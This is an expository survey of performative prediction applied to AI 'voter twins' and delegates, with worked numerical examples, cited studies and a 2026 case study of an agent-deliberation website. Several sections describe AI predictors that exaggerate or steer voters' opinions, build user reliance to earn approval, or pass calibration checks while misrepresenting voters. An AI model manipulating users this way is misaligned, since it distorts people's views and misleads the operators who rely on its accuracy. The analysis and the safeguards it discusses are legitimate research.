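Game theorists had already studied beliefs that survive because nobody tests them. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Levine and Fudenberg describe a state in which each player acts as well as they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. A commuter who believes the coast road is always jammed never takes it, so they never find out that it is clear. Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently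 introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", according to Formenti's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026).

The operator of a stable twin can be in the same position as the commuter. The twin predicts 75% approval and the voter approves 75% of expansions, so every new batch of answers agrees with the model. The operator may wrongly conclude that the voter's own approval rate is 75%. Answers given without the twin would reveal the error, but nobody collects them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there "do not refute the optimality of the model".

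In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine connect such beliefs with Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data may break down when a government changes its economic policy, because people adapt to the new one. They trace both problems to false beliefs about situations that haven't occurred. An operator who expected approval to stay at 75% after withdrawing the twin would make this kind of mistake.

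The comparison is not exact, because a player in a self-confirming equilibrium chooses an action based on a belief, whereas a twin's prediction is both the belief and the action. Retraining doesn't involve any view about what voters would say without the twin. The false belief is held by the operator, or by anyone else who mistakes the twin's output for the voter's independent opinion. An operator who understood the twin's influence on the voter could run the same stable twin without believing anything false.

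A stable twin also only has to be the best fit available, while beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium have to match what the players observe. The twin that can't distinguish libraries from roads is stable, but its 70% prediction is wrong for both, as an operator would see by looking at the two kinds of proposal separately. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe a closer match in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. They study people whose view of the world may be too simple to include the truth, and require only that each person's belief be the best fit to the data their own actions generate. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the truth is among the possibilities these people consider.

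### What the history of versions can reveal

The versions leading up to a stable point can sometimes reveal the influence, although the data at that point can't. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough if people's response is linear and doesn't change over time. In the example, the first three values of θ are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. θ rises by 0.04 and then by 0.008, which is a fifth as much, so ε is 0.2. Subtracting a fifth of the first θ from the second then gives the voter's lean, 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.2.

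The method needs versions of the twin that differ, so an operator can't start using it once the twin has stopped changing. It also fails if the voter's views drift for other reasons, because the operator can't separate that drift from the twin's effect. To measure an increase of 0.8 points, an operator would want to know each approval rate to within about 0.2 points, which takes nearly 50,000 answers per version. Only an operator with many voters who respond in much the same way could collect that many.

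Even unlimited data would leave one ambiguity. Imagine a second voter who would approve 75% of expansions unaided and who moves a fifth of the way towards the exact figure on the screen. This voter approves with probability 0.6 + 0.2θ for any θ, as does the example voter, whose unaided rate is 70%. Starting from the same version, both voters' twins would go through the same sequence and stop at 75%. The second voter's twin would match that voter's unaided view, while the example voter's twin would have shifted its voter by five points. Hardt's calculation gives 70% for both because it assumes that seeing a prediction of 50% is equivalent to seeing none. To tell the two voters apart, the operator would have to ask them questions without showing a prediction.

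## 2021 to 2025: Accuracy gained by making voters more predictable

A stable twin is the best fit to the answers it brings about, but a different twin would bring about different answers and might predict those better than the stable twin predicts its own. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative risk, a model's average error on the answers that its own use brings about. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shifted attention from stable points to finding this optimum directly.

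Earlier papers had concentrated on stable points, which are much easier to find and check than optimal ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to test whether a model is optimal, an operator would have to know how each alternative model would perform on the answers that model would bring about, and the operator can observe those answers only by putting that model into use.

An operator who only wants accuracy would aim for the performative optimum. The operator of a voter twin may reach it partly by changing the voter.

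### Learning and steering in one formula

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a formula that separates learning from steering. Suppose an operator is thinking of replacing the current twin. The new twin's performative risk is

(its error on current answers) + (its error on the answers it would bring about − its error on current answers).

Learning lowers the first term by fitting current answers better, and steering lowers the second by moving people towards answers that the new twin predicts better. The formula is true by definition, because the error on current answers cancels out, but it shows that an operator can gain overall from a twin that fits current answers worse.

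This happens with the example voter, who approves 70% of expansions unaided and has an influence strength of 0.2. The performative risk is 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². Perdomo and colleagues calculated that it is lowest when θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 for this voter.

| Twin | Predicted approval | Approval once in use | Squared error on answers given | Squared error on unaided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
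| Fitted to unaided answers | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 | 0.2100 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| Performative optimum | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 | 0.2278 |

The optimal twin exaggerates the voter's lean. If the operator replaced the stable twin with it, the error on the voter's current answers would rise from 0.1875 to 0.194. Steering would then lower the error by 0.011, leaving it below the stable twin's. Of the three twins, the optimal one has the lowest error in the operator's records but describes the voter's unaided views least accurately.

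Exaggeration can lower the squared error because squaring makes small mismatches very small. Suppose the twin predicts 76% instead of the stable point of 75%. The voter's approval rises to 75.2%, so the prediction is now 0.8 points too high, which adds only 0.00006 to the squared error. But a voter who approves 75.2% of proposals is slightly easier to predict than one who approves 75%, which lowers the error by about 0.001. Further exaggeration keeps lowering the error until the prediction reaches 83%.

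The incentive to steer the voter grows quickly with the twin's influence, ε. If ε were 0.1, the optimal twin would predict a 75% chance of approval and the voter would approve 72.5% of the time, but the twin's error would be only 0.0006 lower than the stable twin's. If ε were 0.3, the optimal twin would predict a 100% chance of approval, and the voter would approve 85% of the time. If ε were −0.2, meaning the voter moves against the prediction, the optimal twin would predict 64% and the voter would approve 67% of the time. The twin would understate the voter's lean because a stronger prediction would push the voter back towards 50%.

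### Why an honest forecast no longer scores best

Forecasters use squared error partly because it rewards honesty, in that the true probability scores best if the prediction can't affect the outcome. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to this property when the prediction influences the outcome.

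They call a prediction honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after making it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found cases where exactly one prediction is honest and another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest unless it expresses complete certainty. So an operator can't remove exaggeration by switching from squared error to another standard measure, such as the logarithmic score used to train language models.

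For squared error and a yes-or-no question, they also proved a limit on how dishonest the best-scoring prediction can be. Its gap from the resulting frequency is at most the influence strength times the prediction's distance from 50%. The example voter's optimal twin reaches this limit, with a gap of 6.7 points (0.2 times 33.3 points).

A scoring rule can make the gap as small as the operator likes, but only for yes-or-no questions. Such a rule must penalize mistakes far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might predict poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the gap that small, so this remedy is incomplete for a twin that predicts which of several parties a voter would choose.

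Even if an AI could make only honest predictions, some could be more accurate than others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers act on the forecast, the real probability of a run would match the published one at 10%, 60% or 90%. The expected squared error is 0.24 at 60% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. An AI that chose the most accurate honest forecast would therefore avoid 60%, but it would have no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though a run would be far more likely at 90%.

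### The stable twin can have the highest error

Miller and colleagues worked out when an operator can find the optimum efficiently. The performative risk of the example voter's twin is bowl-shaped, so an operator could try slightly different twins and keep moving in whichever direction lowers the error. They proved that the risk always has this shape if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit in the convergence theorem for retraining. For squared error in the example, this limit is 0.5, compared with 1 for retraining.

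The proof also requires that the answers voters give in response to a model halfway between two others be no harder to predict than an equal mix of the answers they give in response to those two. Yes-or-no answers meet this condition if the approval rate changes linearly with the model's parameters, as it does for the example voter.

In some cases, the performative risk stays bowl-shaped however strongly predictions influence outcomes. Miller and colleagues give the example of an election forecast where predicting a large margin discourages people from voting. The risk stays bowl-shaped there if changes to the model's parameters raise or lower the final margin proportionally.

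Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst model available. For example, a voter with no lean approves half of all expansions unaided. If the influence strength is 0.6, retraining settles on a prediction of 50%, which is correct but has an error of 0.25. If the twin instead predicted certain approval, the voter would approve 80% and the error would be 0.20. Predicting certain rejection would do equally well, because the voter would then reject 80%. Every prediction in between has a higher error, and 50% has the highest.

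Miller and colleagues prove the general point with a more abstract example. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable points and optima lie within a certain distance of each other, which suggested that stable models would usually be reasonably accurate. But in Miller and colleagues' example, this distance is so large that it doesn't rule out any model, however inaccurate.

Predicting 50% for the undecided voter has the highest performative risk, so an operator would consider it the worst prediction, but the voter might well prefer it because it is the only one that leaves their approval rate unchanged. An influence strength of 0.6 is several times the rough estimate of 0.1 from the Swedish experiments, so a single prediction is unlikely to create such a large conflict between accuracy and fidelity.

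### Calibrated and worthless

Calibration may not be enough to protect voters from exaggeration, even though a twin that predicts 83% when the voter approves 77% is not calibrated. In 2025, Perdomo proved that a forecaster can efficiently find almost perfectly calibrated predictions however people respond to them, but these predictions may be useless.

The proof relies on algorithms for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A forecaster who can stay calibrated against such an opponent can also stay calibrated with voters who react to predictions. One of these algorithms, K29, records its past errors. For each new prediction, it looks for a probability at which its errors on similar questions cancel out, giving more weight to errors from predictions close to that probability. If there is no such probability, it predicts 100% when its past predictions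 were too low on balance, and 0% when they were too high.

Whatever happens next, the new error can't reinforce an existing imbalance. The average miscalibration therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers reduce it to about a tenth. Finally, the forecaster keeps every version it produced and chooses one at random for each prediction.

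The method can also achieve multicalibration, meaning that predictions match outcomes within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Checking for this would reveal the errors of the twin that predicts 70% for both library and road expansions. Perdomo shows that predictions with enough multicalibration are also stable, meaning that no model in a chosen comparison set would have a lower squared error on the same answers. They need not be optimal, because other models would lead to different answers.

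Perdomo's example of a worthless calibrated forecast involves a single yes-or-no outcome. If the forecaster predicts a 50% or lower chance of "yes", the true chance becomes one percentage point higher than the prediction. If the forecaster predicts more than 50%, it becomes one point lower. Any fixed prediction is therefore off by one point. But a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it can be almost perfectly calibrated. The outcome is "yes" about 51% of the time after the lower prediction and 49% of the time after the higher one, so the errors cancel out.

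The squared error is then about 0.25, practically the highest possible in this example, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster predicts 0% instead, "yes" happens 1% of the time and the error is only 0.01. Predicting 100% is equally accurate, because "yes" then happens 99% of the time.

A voter who responded like this would adopt almost any opinion the twin predicted for them. A prediction of 50% would keep them undecided, 0% would make them a firm opponent, and 100% would make them a firm supporter. Each prediction would come true to within a percentage point, so a calibration check could hardly distinguish between the three. Squared error would be equally low at 0% and 100%, and higher at 50%. Neither measure shows what the voter would have said without the prediction.

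An operator can also combine steering with perfect calibration by showing the voter one number and recording another. Suppose the app tells the example voter that they are certain to approve expansions. If the voter responds as before, they approve 80% of them. The operator can then record a forecast of 80%, which is exactly right and has a squared error of 0.16, lower than the 0.183 of the "optimal" twin, which had to show the same number it was scored on. This doesn't require deliberate deception, since an app that displays "you would approve this" for every probability above 50% already shows voters something different from the forecast it records.

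So a twin can be well calibrated and have low error without being faithful to its voter. The records can also mislead an operator about people who don't use the twin. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model's accuracy on existing users of an app carries over to potential users when both may react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. The paper found a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

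*Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) uses the term "self-validating lock-in" for a system that looks good because it has shaped the behaviour it is scored on. Its example is a navigation service whose routing changes traffic, with a cost function that penalises both long and unpredictable journeys. The paper describes the routing strategy with the lowest cost as the stable point. Strictly, the strategy with the lowest cost on the traffic it produces is the performative optimum, and ordinary retraining might settle on a different one.

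### Which training methods would find steering

Rewarding accuracy can lead to steering, depending on whether the training method compares models on the same answers or on the answers each model has brought about.

Ordinary retraining treats voters' latest answers as fixed and looks for the model that fits them best, so the effect a model would have on voters does not improve its score. In Miller and colleagues' analysis, a small change in the model affects performative risk directly, by changing the predictions, and indirectly, by changing the answers. Retraining leaves out the indirect effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, both retraining and gradual versions of it lead to honest predictions. They suggest that such methods could be safer because they do not choose among honest predictions to improve the score.

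An operator could easily reintroduce steering when choosing between finished models, without anyone intending to influence voters. Suppose it randomly assigns one of two twins to each of many people like the example voter. One twin predicts 75% approval and the other 80%, and voters then approve 75% and 76% of the time. The average squared errors are 0.1875 and 0.184, so the exaggerating twin scores better. Chance would often hide such a small difference, so the operator would need nearly 37,000 answers per twin for it to reach two standard errors. But a large platform could collect that many and repeat the test with each new version.

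Some algorithms automate this search. In population-based training, a system trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of models from the best fifth. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that this can directly select models that change their own data. This would happen with voter twins if each model were scored on voters who had seen its predictions.

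Miller and colleagues propose a more deliberate method. The operator first deploys randomly varied models to estimate how people respond to them, then uses these estimates to calculate which model would have the lowest performative risk. In a simulation of loan applicants who adapt to a bank's model, this method needed a few thousand samples, while one that only tried small random changes had not fully converged after a million. An operator who has measured how people respond can therefore steer them with far fewer samples.

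Reinforcement learning could also find the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be written as a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose a twin shows a voter its prediction, the voter answers, and training rewards the twin for a small error. Predictions that earn high rewards become more common, whether the error was small because they described the voter well or because they changed the voter's answer. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models, so they could realistically build a steering twin this way by accident.

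Showing voters the exact percentage does not remove the incentive to make them more predictable either. Suppose a voter moves a fifth of the way from their unaided approval rate of 70% towards the percentage on the screen. Ordinary retraining settles at 70%, but the most accurate twin for this voter predicts 77%, which raises approval to 71% and lowers the squared error from 0.21 to 0.207. An operator who selected twins by their accuracy in use would therefore choose the one that shifts the voter's approval.

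The gains are much smaller at realistic levels of influence. If the same voter moved only a tenth of the way toward the prediction, the most accurate twin would predict 72.5%, shift approval by a quarter of a percentage point, and lower the error by 0.0005. Learning one real detail about the voter would usually improve accuracy far more. Steering voters would improve accuracy substantially only if influence is stronger than the one-week experiments suggest, or if the method can also choose how to present its predictions.

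### Rewarding something other than accuracy

Some predictions are meant to change what they predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) discusses American schools that predict which students may fail to graduate, so that the schools can help them. If the help works and a student graduates, squared error would count the prediction as a mistake. The school could instead use a loss that ignores the prediction's accuracy and only counts students who don't graduate.

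Kim and Perdomo wanted to let decision-makers compare such aims without training a new model for each. They propose a "performative omnipredictor", which estimates how likely an outcome is for each kind of person and each prediction that person might receive. A decision-maker can then choose a loss and calculate the best prediction for each person. These predictions are nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen comparison set, for every loss in a collection fixed before training. They prove that a reasonably small omnipredictor exists even if people's true responses are extremely complicated, provided predictions affect only people's outcomes and not their other characteristics.

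To train a model that accounts for how voters react to predictions, the operator has to assign predictions at random and record what happens. In an example adapted from one of Kim and Perdomo's, half the voters tend to do what they are told they will do, and the other half tend to do the opposite. A simple statistical model that includes the type of voter and the prediction as separate factors finds no pattern, because the two reactions cancel out. A model that combines the two factors shows that the operator can get more approvals by telling the first half "you would approve" and the second half "you would reject".

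Depending on the loss, the same model can serve the voter or someone who wants to manipulate the voter. To account for the voter's interests, the operator might add a penalty for moving their answers, such as ten times the square of the shift in the example voter's approval rate. The best twin then predicts 70%, the voter's unaided rate, instead of 83%. But the voter still approves 74%, because even a correct prediction moves this voter. A heavier penalty would reduce the shift only by making the twin's predictions vaguer, until it predicted 50% for everything.

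The penalty works better for a voter who moves towards the exact figure on the screen. It pulls the prediction towards 70%, where the twin's prediction is accurate and does not shift the voter. In both cases, the operator has to know the unaided rate, which means asking some voters without showing them a prediction.

Adding the penalty to ordinary retraining would not change where the twin settles. Miller and colleagues show that a penalty that depends only on people's answers leaves the stable points unchanged, because retraining treats those answers as fixed. The example twin would still settle at 75%, however large the penalty. To protect the voter this way, the operator would have to use a method that takes the twin's influence into account, and those same methods can find steering. The operator would also have to measure that influence first, most directly by showing real voters random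 predictions about their own political views.

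## 2022 to 2026: Voters whose opinions and reliance build up over time

An experiment that shows voters random predictions for a week measures only their first reaction. The basic theory has a similar limitation, because it treats people's answers as depending only on the model currently in use. But voters remember earlier predictions and may check new ones less carefully as they get used to the app.

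### Answers that depend on earlier versions

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a rule that depends on both the current model and people's previous answers. In one of their examples, people move only part of the way each round towards the answers the current model would eventually bring about. Every earlier model still has some effect, but its weight shrinks by the same proportion each round.

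Suppose the example voter's approval moves only a quarter of the way toward its new level each month. A twin that predicts 70% would eventually raise approval to 74%, but after one month approval is only 71%. If the operator retrains every month, approval rises to 71.8% and then 72.4% over the next two months. It still settles at the same stable point, 75%. But each retraining now closes only a fifth of the remaining gap rather than four-fifths, so closing 98% of the gap takes 18 retrainings instead of three.

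An operator who tested this twin for a month would find a shift of one percentage point, a fifth of the eventual shift. Hardt's method of estimating influence from three successive versions would instead overestimate the influence, because it doesn't account for the voter's slow response. The first three values of θ are now 0.2, 0.21 and 0.218, so the second rise is 80% as large as the first. The method would therefore put influence strength at 0.8, when it is really 0.2, and the voter's unaided approval rate at 55%.

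Memory can also stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε now limits how strongly people's answers respond to the current model and to their own previous answers. For squared error, this means an ε below 0.5, compared with 1 in the 2020 theorem. In their counterexample, each answer is 1 plus ε times the previous answer plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous answer, so each change in the answer is 2ε times as large as the last, or 1.2 times if ε is 0.6. The example voter avoids this problem because the weights on old and new responses add up to 1, so retraining converges for any positive influence strength below 1.

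People may also react at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants: one responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest, although the difference later disappeared. Similarly, voters who open an app every day would react to a newer version of their twin than voters who open it once a month. This makes it harder to measure influence by pooling many voters.

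One remedy is to retrain only after people's answers have stopped changing under the current version. In the simulation, this usually took fewer retrainings but more time overall. The operators of a voter twin might accept the delay, because they would also learn how far each version eventually moves people. For the example voter, a year with the first version would raise approval to 73.9%, almost that version's full effect.

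The figure of a quarter a month is only an illustration. Brown and colleagues acknowledge there is no clear way to verify that people follow any fixed rule of this kind. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world. They say doing so could be very expensive or even unethical.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by assuming nothing about how people's answers depend on the past. They show that an operator can still produce a "performatively stable sequence" of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have predicted the same answers noticeably better on average over the whole period. If the loss is strongly convex, the operator can do this by fitting each version to all the answers so far, as with stable mixtures. For a single approval rate, their bound implies that after 1,000 answers the sequence's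 average squared error is at most about 0.008 higher than the best fixed model's.

This guarantee limits prediction error but not drift. Suppose a twin gradually turns an undecided voter into a firm supporter. The best fixed model for the whole period would predict something in between, and the operator's sequence of versions could easily match its accuracy. Both are scored on the answers that the sequence brought about, so the guarantee would hold even if the voter ended up far from their unaided view. The models also need not converge.

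### Relying on the twin more and more

A voter's opinions can stay the same while the voter accepts the twin's suggestions more often. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies this for any AI that can only give advice. Reliance, r, is the share of a person's choices that currently follow the AI's suggestion. It changes in each round according to the rule

next r = (1 − δ)r + η(1 − r).

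Decay, δ, is the share of existing reliance that fades each round. Growth, η, is the share of the remaining independent choices that the person starts to hand over each round. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, r rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.185 and 0.257 over the first three rounds. It passes one half in the ninth round and settles at η/(η + δ), or about 0.67, where growth and decay cancel out.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't find the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places. Oberman calls the level at which reliance settles performatively stable, although what stays constant there is the person's habit, and Oberman's model involves no retraining.

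A safety check at launch can easily miss this growth. Suppose a regulator asks how far a single suggestion could change what a person does. In this model the change is at most r, because the person ignores the AI the rest of the time. At launch r is zero, so the AI passes. Checking every later message against the current value of r would not help either, since no message can exceed that limit, even when r has reached 0.67. Oberman proves that the launch value alone cannot guarantee that people will keep any control. A useful guarantee must also account for how long the relationship will last.

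Whether the AI encourages reliance depends on its reward. Oberman considers an AI rewarded for its user's approval, and assumes that people who rely on it more also approve of it more. In the main example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units immediately and raises it by 0.01 units in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The gains take 15 later rounds to outweigh the loss, so the AI that gets the most approval never sends such a message in a 15-round session, but does in a 16-round session. People might use a voter twin for years, which could give it enough rounds to benefit from building reliance.

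Rewarding accuracy could create the same incentive. If the operator counts a prediction as correct whenever a voter follows the twin's suggestion, recorded accuracy rises as voters rely on the twin more, even if the twin gets no better at predicting how they would answer unaided.

Oberman analyses two safeguards. The first is a cap on r, which an app could enforce by, for example, hiding its suggestions on half of all questions. The cap limits how much control the person can lose from then on, as long as neither the AI nor the person's growing habit can loosen it. But the AI may still gain by building reliance up to the cap. The second is a memory reset, which returns r to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If resets come often enough, the AI never gains by building reliance. But they don't limit reliance between resets, so with growth of 0.1 and no decay, r could reach 0.77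 within 15 rounds. Neither safeguard undoes what the person has already done on the AI's advice.

A reset would work poorly for a voter twin because deleting its memory removes the information about the voter that makes the twin useful, while the voter's habit of accepting suggestions may remain. Oberman accounts for that habit by letting a trusting user's reliance restart above zero. A cap seems more practical, although voters would have to do more of the work the twin was meant to save them.

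Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work. Such changes may matter little for driving directions, but a vote is supposed to express what the voter wants, so for voters they matter more than changes in reliance. A voter who follows the twin on two-thirds of questions but whose opinions haven't changed can regain control by ignoring it. If the twin has changed the voter's opinions, the voter may go on casting the same votes after deleting the app. Their reliance, r, would then be zero, and a regulator who monitored only r would miss the change in opinions.

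The two kinds of drift can also look identical in the operator's records. If a voter's approval rises from 70% to 75%, the voter may like expansions more, or may no longer bother to reject the twin's suggestions. Brown and colleagues' model describes how answers change over time but doesn't distinguish these causes.

### A delegate that learns from its own votes

As voters rely more on a delegate, more of the votes in the operator's records come from the delegate itself. Let m be the share of the training data that consists of the delegate's own votes, and suppose for now that it votes at the rates it predicts, such as approving 60% of the time when it predicts 60%. The rest of the data are the voter's answers, which the delegate influences as before. Retraining then gives

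next θ = mθ + (1 − m)(μ + εθ).

The stable point is still μ/(1 − ε), or 75% approval for the example voter, because the delegate's own votes match its predictions and so don't shift them. But those votes also preserve its mistakes, so each retraining leaves a share m + (1 − m)ε of any error. With an influence strength of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Delegate's own votes as a share of the data | Error left by each retraining | Retrainings needed to remove 98% of the error |
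|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 60% | 8 |
| 80% | 84% | 23 |
| 95% | 96% | 96 |
| 100% | 100% | Never |

Slow correction matters most when a voter changes their mind. Suppose the delegate has settled at 75%, and the voter then turns against expansions and would approve only 40% unaided. If the operator trained only on the voter's answers, the delegate would predict 45% after one retraining. If 80% of the training data were the delegate's own votes, it would still predict slightly more than 50% after six retrainings. With monthly updates, it would keep voting for most expansions for half a year after its voter turned against them.

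A delegate trained only on its own votes learns nothing about the voter. If each version were trained on a small sample, such as 20 votes cast by the previous version, chance would also move the approval rate up or down each time, and nothing would correct it. Eventually the delegate would approve everything or reject everything.

These calculations assume that each version reproduces the approval rate in its training data exactly. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when models reproduce their training data less accurately. In each round of their experiments, they added some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the latest model, then trained a new model on everything collected so far. They proved that if each model adds at most a certain bias to that of its training data, the total bias can never exceed that amount divided by the share of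 new examples that people labelled. If models label 80% of the new examples, the limit is five times the bias that each model can add.

In a test on images, half of which showed dogs, the bias hardly grew: the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels. Accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. The bias was much worse for photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the original labels were female. The first model labelled 90% of the people in them as female, and the share rose to 97% after 16 rounds. It reached 95% even when people supplied half of the new labels.

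The limit is probably too low for voter twins, because the human labels in these experiments always came from people whom the model had not influenced. Suppose every version of a delegate predicts approval one point above the rate in its training data, perhaps because of a language model's own slant, like the one Peng and colleagues found in their twins. Suppose also that 80% of those data are the delegate's own votes. If the delegate didn't influence the voter, its predictions would end up five points too high, exactly at the limit. With an influence strength of 0.2, they would end up about six points above the stable point.

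A model that learns from its own output also drifts much further when it picks its most likely answer than when it samples from several plausible ones. Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model complete sentences and then learn partly from its own completions. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text.

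A delegate that always casts the more likely vote can have two stable points, and training mostly on its own votes pushes them further apart. Suppose those votes make up 80% of the data. If the first version of the example voter's delegate predicts less than 50% approval for expansions, the delegate settles at a prediction of 12.5%, although the voter still approves 62.5% of the expansions they decide for themselves. If the first version predicts more than 50%, the delegate settles at about 96%.

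An operator can prevent most of this by leaving the delegate's votes out of the training data. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations so they could avoid training their model on its own output. A delegate's operator doesn't need watermarks, since it already knows which votes the delegate cast. Drafts that a voter leaves unedited are harder to classify, because the voter may have agreed with them or never read them.

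### Voters who notice and resist

A voter who notices the drift could use the twin less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who react this way to recommended content. A person's original opinion and the opinions of people around them constantly influence their current opinion, and clicking on an item moves it towards that item. Whenever their current opinion is further from the original than they will tolerate, they become less likely to click again.

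They prove that if the recommendations are strong enough to push the person past this tolerance, the chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The person's opinion then returns to where it began, unless there is social influence, in which case the recommendations can still affect the person through friends who keep clicking. The person also misses out on content they would have enjoyed, so resisting is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their original opinion.

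This is a valid objection to the more alarming models, since people can put a device away. But the result comes from theory and simulation, and it assumes that people know their original opinion and can tell how far they have moved from it. In the 2018 Swedish experiments, participants failed to correct about half of the altered answers, even though these reversed views they had stated minutes earlier. A drift of one point a month would be much harder to notice, and on an unfamiliar question, a voter may have no original opinion to return to.

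Resistance can also distort the operator's records. Voters who dislike the twin's influence will tend to leave, and the remaining users will be those who mind it least or haven't noticed it, so the twin's measured accuracy could rise. A voter who stops opening the app may not escape the twin's influence if a delegate keeps voting for them.

Other people may stay and try to teach the algorithm what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of somebody who wants calm music while working but finds it hard to stop listening to a favourite singer. A music service that maximises listening time will recommend the singer. To change this, the listener has to refuse those songs often enough that recommending them no longer maximises listening time, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

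Shirali proves that this works only for users who look far enough ahead. How far depends partly on how other users behave, and it can be a long way. For less patient users, the effort isn't worth it, and they are effectively trained to serve the algorithm's objective. A voter twin built only for accuracy conflicts less with its voter's interests than a service that sells advertising, but correcting it still takes effort now for benefits that mostly come later.

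In Shirali's model, users need far less foresight to resist if they can signal strong disinterest through a small effort that brings no direct benefit, such as an extra click. A voter twin could, for example, offer a button that marks a prediction as wrong without asking the voter to work out the right answer.

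## 2026: What happened on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people

Habermolt users can correct anything their AI agents write for them, but hardly any have done so. When Low and colleagues described the website in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations, and 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions, about 15 each. These records show what the agents do while their users are away, but they reveal much less about what the users think.

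### From an interview to a group statement

A new user starts by chatting with their agent. The agent has instructions to keep its messages short, ask one question at a time and save to its memory anything meaningful the user says about their values. This memory is a single text document that the agent uses in every deliberation. Users can also ask for a longer interview about one topic before their agent joins the discussion of it.

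After that, the agent runs on a schedule the user sets. Each time, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory, without asking the user. Its instructions require a clear position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, and they forbid hedging phrases such as "however". If the memory doesn't clearly indicate a position, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position.

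Next, the agents look for a statement the group can share. Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a candidate statement, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The website picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs by how many agents prefer each one. A candidate that wins all its comparisons always wins overall. There are no rounds, so agents can propose new candidates at any time. The website places each new candidate in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update their rankings.

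Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements, and the website recalculates the result after each edit. To bring people back, it sends a weekly email about one thing their agent has done. A language model scores each item the user hasn't reviewed by its risk of misrepresenting them, and the email features the highest-scoring item.

### Opinions that resemble one another

Low and colleagues couldn't directly measure whether an opinion matched its user's view, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares texts that a computer has represented as vectors. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and lower for texts that differ more.

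| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, by an agent that Habermolt hosts | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user runs elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory that the group counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about 35 words. Many of these memories may have contained nothing about the topic.

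Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and the similarity of its opinion to the others was 0.15. Agents that users ran elsewhere presumably used a wider range of language models, yet their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues therefore suspect that language models in general default to similar answers to such questions.

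The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is suggestive, but it rests on only 33 interview-based opinions. People who complete an interview about a topic probably care more about it and may have more unusual views. The interviews may also have covered topics on which people disagree more. The measure compares texts, not positions, so opinions for and against a ban on phones in schools could score as very similar because they use the same words. The results are consistent with those of Peng and colleagues, whose twins also leaned towards the model's defaults.

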